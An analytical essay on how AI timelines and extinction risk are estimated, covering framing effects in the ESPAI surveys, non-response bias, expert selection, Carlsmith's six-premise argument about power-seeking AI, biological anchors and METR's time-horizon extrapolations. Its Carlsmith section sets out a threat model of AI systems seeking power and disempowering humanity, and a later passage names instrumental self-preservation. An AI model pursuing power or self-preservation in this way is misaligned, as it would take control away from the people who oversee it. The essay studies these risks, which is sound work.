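The choice between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions affects every date in ESPAI. In 2023, the 875 researchers who answered the fixed-probabilities version, naming a year for each probability, gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040. The 837 who answered the fixed-years version, giving a probability for each year, put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight.

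AI Impacts' first survey had already found the same effect in all its questions about dates. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, research on forecasting offers no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate.

A more recent experiment gives some reason to prefer fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble. Participants either gave values for fixed probabilities or divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. The correlation between their accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed ranges. Fixed probabilities therefore identify skilled forecasters better, but that doesn't make a group's average date correct. Some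 participants also entered the values for fixed probabilities in an impossible order, which suggests that this format confused them.

Confusion could also make the fixed-years dates too late. ESPAI asks for the probability that HLMI arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years, so each answer should include the previous one. Suppose a respondent treats them as separate periods:

| Period | Her probability for that period | Correct answer for the end of the period | What she enters |
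|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Years 10 to 20 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Years 20 to 40 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A respondent who misreads the question might think HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years, but the survey would record 40 years. Grace and colleagues removed 117 answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100% and who had given falling probabilities on another question. Anyone who misread the question but never gave falling probabilities would have stayed in the data. Such people would have to be very common to double the group's waiting time, so misreading is probably a small part of the explanation.

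The fixed-probabilities framing may bias answers in the opposite direction. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely suggests that such a year exists. Respondents who doubt this can write "never", but many people will just give a year.

The framing also matters when comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked for years at fixed probabilities, and so did the organizers of the February 2026 summit on AI safety. Their results are most comparable to the 2040 date from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 ESPAI survey, not to 2047. Using 2040 cuts the gap between ESPAI and the summit's median of 2033 from 14 years to seven.

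Comparisons between ESPAI rounds are more reliable, because each round uses both framings. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers really had moved their estimates earlier.

Surveying more people would not remove the effect of wording. Averaging helps when people's errors point in different directions, but everyone in a group reads the same wording. Grace and colleagues treat the large framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers may not be accurate.

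### Part and whole

The median answer was 10% for ESPAI's question about humans losing control of AI and dying out as a result, but 5% for its general question about AI causing human extinction. The first event is one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely. A person who gave both answers would be committing what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

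No respondent did this, because each saw only one of the questions. Because so many answers are round numbers, the medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups, as they do the change between 2023 and 2024. The shares who gave at least 10% were close, at 47% and 51%. If four in every 100 people in the general group had answered 10% instead of 5%, the two medians would have been equal.

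Random assignment could produce a gap of four points by luck. With 1,321 and 661 answers, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary between random samples, is

√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 661) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

Two groups with identical views would differ by four points or more, in one direction or the other, about 9% of the time.

However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the same pair of medians, 5% and 10%, for 2022. That round had only 149 answers to the general question and 162 to the control question, so it is weak evidence against luck as the explanation. The control question may draw higher answers because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. If so, some people who answered the general question had probably not thought of every way AI could cause extinction.

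Medians can also hide an effect. The median answer was 5% for both the general question and the 100-year question, but 41% of people gave at least 10% on the 100-year question, six points fewer than on the general one. Adding a deadline should lower the answers, and this difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is less likely to be luck than the four-point gap.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in the FAQ that the three versions together support a median of at least 5% for the general risk of extinction from AI. Extinction within 100 years and extinction through loss of control are both special cases of that risk, so if the median for each is at least 5%, the general median should be too. The argument holds even though the medians are inconsistent, provided that people who write 5% believe the probability is 5%.

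### Percentages or odds

An experiment with members of the public casts doubt on that. As part of its work on XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

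| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" answer | First estimate ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The experiment introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it can't show which caused the drop. In comments on the institute's announcement, one reader argued that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people know odds from lotteries and other rare events. Another suspected the examples and suggested a test that could separate the two explanations, in which one group would see the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another would see common events as odds (1 in 6 for a die landing on 5).

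The lower answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. They imply that extinction from AI is a third as likely as a particular newborn becoming president. They also imply that the chance of extinction from all causes is less than a ten-thousandth of the 0.074% that XPT's superforecasters gave for extinction from nuclear war alone. Most participants probably had no number in mind and were guided by the question.

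No one knows whether experts would do the same. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by only three orders of magnitude, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

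Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to think that ESPAI's 5% is not a tiny probability in disguise:

- A person who really believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many researchers gave much higher answers, such as 10% or 50%. It would be strange if all of these also stood for tiny numbers, or if many people truly believed in a risk above 10% but few believed in one around 5%.
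- To her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if others repeat it, they would still have to show that the odds format gives more reliable answers.
- People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have had more chances to compare its risks with other rare events, yet they don't give lower estimates. In 2023, their median for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

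The first argument is stronger against rounding than against anchoring, in which people start from a number that the question suggests. An anchored respondent has no private estimate of 0.0001% to round up, and may write 5% because it sounds like "unlikely but possible". The last argument is also weaker than it looks, because worrying about AI can lead people to think about it more.

Her strongest point is about the higher answers. A researcher who gives extinction a 50% chance clearly thinks it far more likely than one in a million, and in 2024 about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. A different format might lower many of the small answers, and perhaps the median, but the mean depends mostly on the large ones.

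Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% would be more accurate as tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this correction would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean. But it could greatly lower a geometric mean of odds.

### Votes and probabilities

LEAP's 23% for "rapid progress" by the end of 2030 is a predicted share of the panel's votes. The Forecasting Research Institute first misreported it as a probability, then corrected the error. Converting it into a probability requires knowing how each panelist expects the others to vote.

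If a panelist predicts a share *s* overall, and expects a share *h* if progress is rapid and *f* if it isn't, her own probability of rapid progress is

p = (s − f) ÷ (h − f)

Four panelists could all answer 23% and mean different things:

| Panelist | Expected share if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 90% | 5% | 21% |
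| C | 60% | 5% | 33% |
| D | 70% | 20% | 6% |

D thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of her colleagues to see it anyway.

The difference affects any overall forecast calculated from LEAP's conditional estimates of mass death. Suppose C and D both give a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. That scenario then adds 3.3 percentage points to C's overall risk and only 0.6 to D's. Using a 23% probability of rapid progress for everyone would add 2.3 points to both.

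The corrected text describes the question accurately, but some panelists probably misread it when they answered. At least one superforecaster has said he gave his own probability instead of predicting the vote. The published average therefore mixes answers to two questions in unknown proportions.

Panelists may also misjudge their colleagues. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which AI researchers' median probability that AI will have subjective experience was 25% for 2034. When 269 of them guessed what other AI researchers would say, the median guess was 50%. LEAP's task may be easier in one respect, because panelists will vote after seeing what AI can do in 2030, but they have to predict both the technology and the panel's reaction to it.

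The scenarios could also influence the answers. In the slow one, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. No scenario described less progress, so a panelist who expected less still had to predict how votes would be split among the three. Asking panelists for their own probabilities as well would remove the confusion between votes and beliefs, but the institute would have no objective way to score those answers.

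## Who is asked, and who answers?

AI Impacts treats anyone with a recent paper at a leading AI venue as an expert. LEAP's organizers picked people policymakers would be likely to consult, XPT added superforecasters, and the February 2026 summit polled people who lead work on AI safety. Both the people and the questions differed between surveys, and the groups' median estimates of the chance of disaster by 2100 range from 0.38% to 25%.

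### Kinds of expertise

People who build AI systems know what the systems can do and how fast they have improved. Predicting when companies will replace their accountants with AI also requires some knowledge of economics, and predicting whether AI would turn against people requires a theory of how it acquires goals. Superforecasters may know little about any of this, but they have a record of judging evidence well.

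In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of AI progress made by LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than these experts did. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts for AI that reliably does a day's programming.

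Estimates of risk depend much more on the group. XPT's AI experts gave extinction from AI a median probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he had emailed. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

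| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field counted ten safety researchers in the first column, but probably only seven rated the statements, since all of their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The gap on the first two statements is too wide to dismiss even with so few people, but a larger sample could easily change its size.

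The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Perhaps people worry less because they haven't met the arguments, or perhaps those who find the danger implausible see little reason to read about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

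### The 85% who did not answer

A survey suffers from non-response bias when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. If *r* is the response rate, then

true share = *r* × share among respondents + (1 − *r*) × share among non-respondents

For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 researchers. About 8% of the emails bounced, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining 18,459 people responded. Of the respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If only 40% of the non-respondents would have said the same, the share among all 18,459 would be about 43% (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 40%).

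A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if people fail to respond for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a deadline. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% would be normal for a mailing as large as theirs. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a critic countered that some medical journals want at least 60%. Neither benchmark shows whether the researchers who didn't respond hold different views from those who did.

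AI Impacts tried to attract people regardless of their opinions, partly by keeping the invitation vague. In a pilot, researchers offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts then offered it to everyone. Payment should help because it gives people without strong feelings about the subject a reason to take part. But the invitation linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would cover extinction.

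The researchers also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups answered less often than others, but their members' answers suggest this did little to raise the risk estimates.

| Group | Participation | Views of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as in academia |
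| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
| People from Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | Median of 10% for extinction or similar, against 5% for North America and Europe |

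More answers from Asia would, if anything, have raised the overall estimate. But this check only covers traits found in researchers' public profiles, which rarely include their views on human extinction.

### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

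Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asks about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her asking her to do extra work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers and people eager to be heard.

The assumption about HLMI can't account for the 5% figure, because the three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment don't include it and their medians were no lower. Mitchell's suspicion has some support. Highly cited researchers did answer less often, although their views were much like everyone else's. But only 48% of people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so that group's median was below 5%.

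Katja Grace answered many of the criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. She argues that few people could have quit the survey in protest at the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, and they could have seen only the first three pages. Only the third page mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

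Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of concern about it. Only about 10% of respondents had thought about it "a great deal".

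This is a good answer to the charge that worried activists produced the 5%. But dismissive researchers may still have stayed away, because they could be missing from every subgroup, including the one that had thought little about AI's impacts. It also supports Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis, since many respondents had hardly considered the question before. In the 2024 discussion, Paul Christiano called this a much larger complication than non-response. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates and defends the survey mainly as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

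### How far the median could move

Suppose that a fraction *a* of all the invited researchers would have given extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance and stayed away for that reason, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The share of all researchers who would give at least 5% is then

57.8% × (1 − *a*)

The median stays at 5% as long as this share is above half. The mean, 9% among respondents, shrinks by the same factor.

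| Unconcerned researchers who stayed away, as a share of everyone invited | Share of all researchers giving at least 5% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8% | 5% | 9.0% |
| 8.5% | 52.9% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 13.5% | 50.0% | On the edge | 7.8% |
| 20% | 46.2% | Below 5% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 40.5% | Below 5% | 6.3% |

The second row corresponds to Grace's guess that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions (10% of 85% is 8.5%), though she thinks even that is unlikely. The guess comes from an informal poll in 2024, in which two of 12 non-respondents gave such a reason. If that were the true proportion and all of these people would have answered 0%, *a* would be 14.2% and the median would fall just below 5%. Twelve people are far too few to establish the proportion, but the example shows that a fairly small share of such non-respondents could bring the median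 below 5%.

Christiano approached the problem from the other side, by asking how much more likely concerned researchers were to respond. If they were *k* times as likely, and a share *s* of respondents are concerned, the true share is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. With *k* = 3, the true share would be about 18%, but he found such a strong effect implausible. He considered *k* = 1.5 more realistic because the largest differences between demographic groups were about that size. This would make the true share 31%. He also allowed for an equal bias in the opposite direction.

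The same formula shows that the median for extremely bad outcomes falls below 5% once *k* exceeds 1.37, so a bias that Christiano considers realistic would be enough to lower it that far. The broader finding is much less sensitive to this bias. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, 31% of all researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

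### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a larger survey with a lower response rate. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and offered no payment. Grace puts their response rate at 4%, while they put it at 7.6%. The two figures count different things:

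| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The fairest comparison is probably between completed surveys, which gives about 5% for this survey and 14% for ESPAI in 2023.

Responsible AI UK, a British research program, also reported this survey, under the headline that researchers are not very concerned about existential risk. Its article, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the same University College London team, the same 3,718 written answers and the same list of worries. Karanam also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), covers the same 4,260 people, so all three publications draw on one survey.

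The 3% comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control for 4.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together they make up at most 8.4%, because the team could put one answer in several categories. Even the largest category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction without naming extinction as their biggest worry. Similarly, someone who lives near a fault line might worry most about their mortgage, because it is due every month, and still think there is a 5% chance that an earthquake will destroy their house. If all 4,260 researchers gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about something else, the survey would have found that 0% named extinction.

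O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions exclude other ways of thinking about risk. Their own question does not measure how serious people consider their second or third worry. They also accept that the people who chose to answer probably do not perfectly represent the field.

One of their results supports Dietterich. Only 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

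### Safety leaders

The 25% median from the February 2026 summit came from 59 people invited to an event about existential risk, so the organizers had selected them partly for their beliefs. People also select themselves when they choose a career in AI safety. Suppose 800 of 1,000 researchers give disaster a 2% chance and 200 give it 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field gets eight people who say 2% and 40 who say 30%. The median is then 30% in the field, compared with 2% among all 1,000 researchers.

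The safety researchers in this example could still be right. Some people enter the field because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. They may understand the danger better than colleagues who never studied those arguments, but a survey of the field can't show whether they do.

Critics made several of these points when the organizers published the results. One wrote that the summit drew on a single cluster of like-minded people, who represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and that attendees had received memos by prominent members of that cluster to read. He thought that presenting the poll as the view of the field's leaders mostly gave more attention to people who were already widely heard. Another critic thought such events should include groups such as academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and the Machine Intelligence Research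 Institute. The median would probably have been lower with more academics and higher with more people from the institute.

An organizer agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any of them. The disputed memos argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, so they are more likely to have affected the answers about spending priorities than to have affected the 25% figure.

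### Employers and funders

People who work for AI companies have money at stake, but it isn't obvious which way that should skew their answers, since talk of enormous power can attract investors and talk of extinction can attract regulators. The clearest difference is between company leaders and other experts. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the LEAP panel rejected the leaders' early dates for human-level AI, and the panel's industry members had much the same views as its other experts. If financial interest shapes forecasts of progress, it seems to affect executives more than their staff.

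ESPAI's industry and academic respondents had the same median estimate of risk. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. None of the company researchers named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organizations. These differences could reflect financial interest, but people may also choose an employer that suits views they already hold.

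The surveys' funding has also drawn criticism. Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for LEAP, promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect that this connection influences how ESPAI frames its questions about extinction.

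Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the funding also went to paying respondents to reduce bias, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that while trying to bias the results. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of rigging the answers, but a weaker one against the suspicion that funders influence which questions researchers ask. O'Donovan's team, which had public funding and an interest in making AI research more democratic, asked about everyday worries and recommended more dialogue with the public.

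## Can the probabilities be calculated from an argument or a trend?

Some researchers calculate an estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument or by extending a trend, instead of surveying people. Readers can check every step and replace any number they disagree with.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

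His argument has six premises. The probability of each is conditional on all the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
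| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number but did not derive any of them. For the fourth premise, he expected people to get warnings from smaller failures first but was pessimistic about international cooperation. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and is very far from disempowering everyone.

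Small changes to the individual probabilities can change their product a lot. Raising the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points each gives 12%, and lowering them by 10 points each gives 1.8%. Someone slightly too pessimistic about one premise is probably too pessimistic about the others, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out. When Carlsmith entered his own lowest and highest plausible values, he got about 1% and 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

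### What others gave for the same premises

Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also asked superforecasters about the premises and collected their final answers in May 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' medians and five of the reviewers' estimates.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
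|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
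| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's estimate differs from the others mainly because of the probabilities he gave the third and fifth premises. If he had given each 40%, as Carlsmith did, his result would be 0.7%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate (1%) was lower than Carlsmith's (5%), but they were more worried than he was about the first half of the argument. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought people would probably build APS systems and find them hard to align, but would almost always contain the damage.

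Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, since it concerns how bad a future under AI control would be.

### The multi-step objection

Some reviewers objected that dividing a claim into many steps lowers the final probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If six steps are each 99% likely and a cautious forecaster gives each one 90%, their combined probability comes out at 53% instead of 94%.

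People may also fail to take the earlier steps into account. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and that each of three steps toward disaster has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each step is 50% likely when considered alone, so a forecaster who treats them as unrelated gets 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%

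because the first step, if it happens, is strong evidence that the world is careless and the other steps will follow.

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. Neither gap proves that splitting the question into steps biased the answers. Kokotajlo may have included other routes to disaster in his 65%, and multiplying the superforecasters' medians can give a different result from multiplying each forecaster's answers and then taking the median.

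Carlsmith replied that a direct estimate has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. Some events do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is close to his first answer, but the match is weak evidence because he already knew that answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Splitting an outcome into steps can also raise the estimated risk. Nate Soares, another reviewer, argued that survival, rather than disaster, needs many things to go right. If survival took six steps and a forecaster gave each at most a 90% chance, she would put the risk of disaster at 47% or more. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which outcome she splits.

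### Disasters outside the six premises

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives a lower bound even on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise, or release one by accident. A system might also seek power without having all three APS properties. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which brings his 2021 estimate to 6% or 7%.

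Carlsmith left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as a dictator using obedient AI to take permanent control. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, so these other routes added 5 to 10 percentage points to his estimate. Carlsmith defends his argument by saying that the premises capture his main uncertainties, and that he would be much less worried if one of them turned out to be false. The argument is therefore useful for explaining his view, but his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

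### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's first premise is a forecast of timing, and researchers have tried to calculate that too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she used biology as a guide. Her lowest "anchor" was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Several anchors in between combined the size of the brain with assumptions about how much training a neural network needs.

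Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and developers' spending. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The weights matter a lot because the lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If better hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets together multiplied the available computation by ten every two years, going from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 34 years. Cotra took the anchors from biology, but she had to judge which of them was relevant to AI.

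### METR's time horizon

Newer calculations often start from what AI systems can already do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization measures this. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

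p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the AI succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour ones, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

The hours measure how difficult a task is, and the AI itself usually works much faster. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do any office work that takes a person two days. Computers can check the answers to METR's tasks automatically, and the people METR times are new to the problem, like freelancers on their first day.

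### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches a required length *H* is

months = doubling time × log₂(H ÷ h)

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a convenient starting point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Suppose AI could take over most programming once its 50% horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings, which would take 28 months, until September 2028.

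The next table varies the doubling time and the required horizon. The longest doubling time, seven months, is the one METR (2026) found in its original data for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | Three years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| 5.5 months | November 2027 | July 2029 | April 2030 |
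| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 | May 2031 |

The dates span almost four years, even though every row assumes steady exponential growth. A stricter standard of 80% reliability at one year of work, with *b* still at 1, adds two doublings and moves the September 2028 date to May 2029.

An error in the starting point matters less. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move the date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people.

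Assuming a constant doubling time is much riskier. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each took 10% longer, seven would take 38 months. We can't tell from the past trend which of these patterns is right, partly because equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

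The trend may also not hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations imply. He found that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR has started to test work that is harder to score, and published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast for all of AI research has to include such work, so a time horizon for programming is not enough.

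### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's more worried reviewers, now forecast dates at the AI Futures Project. Their model simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Progress depends on "effective compute", which is processing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

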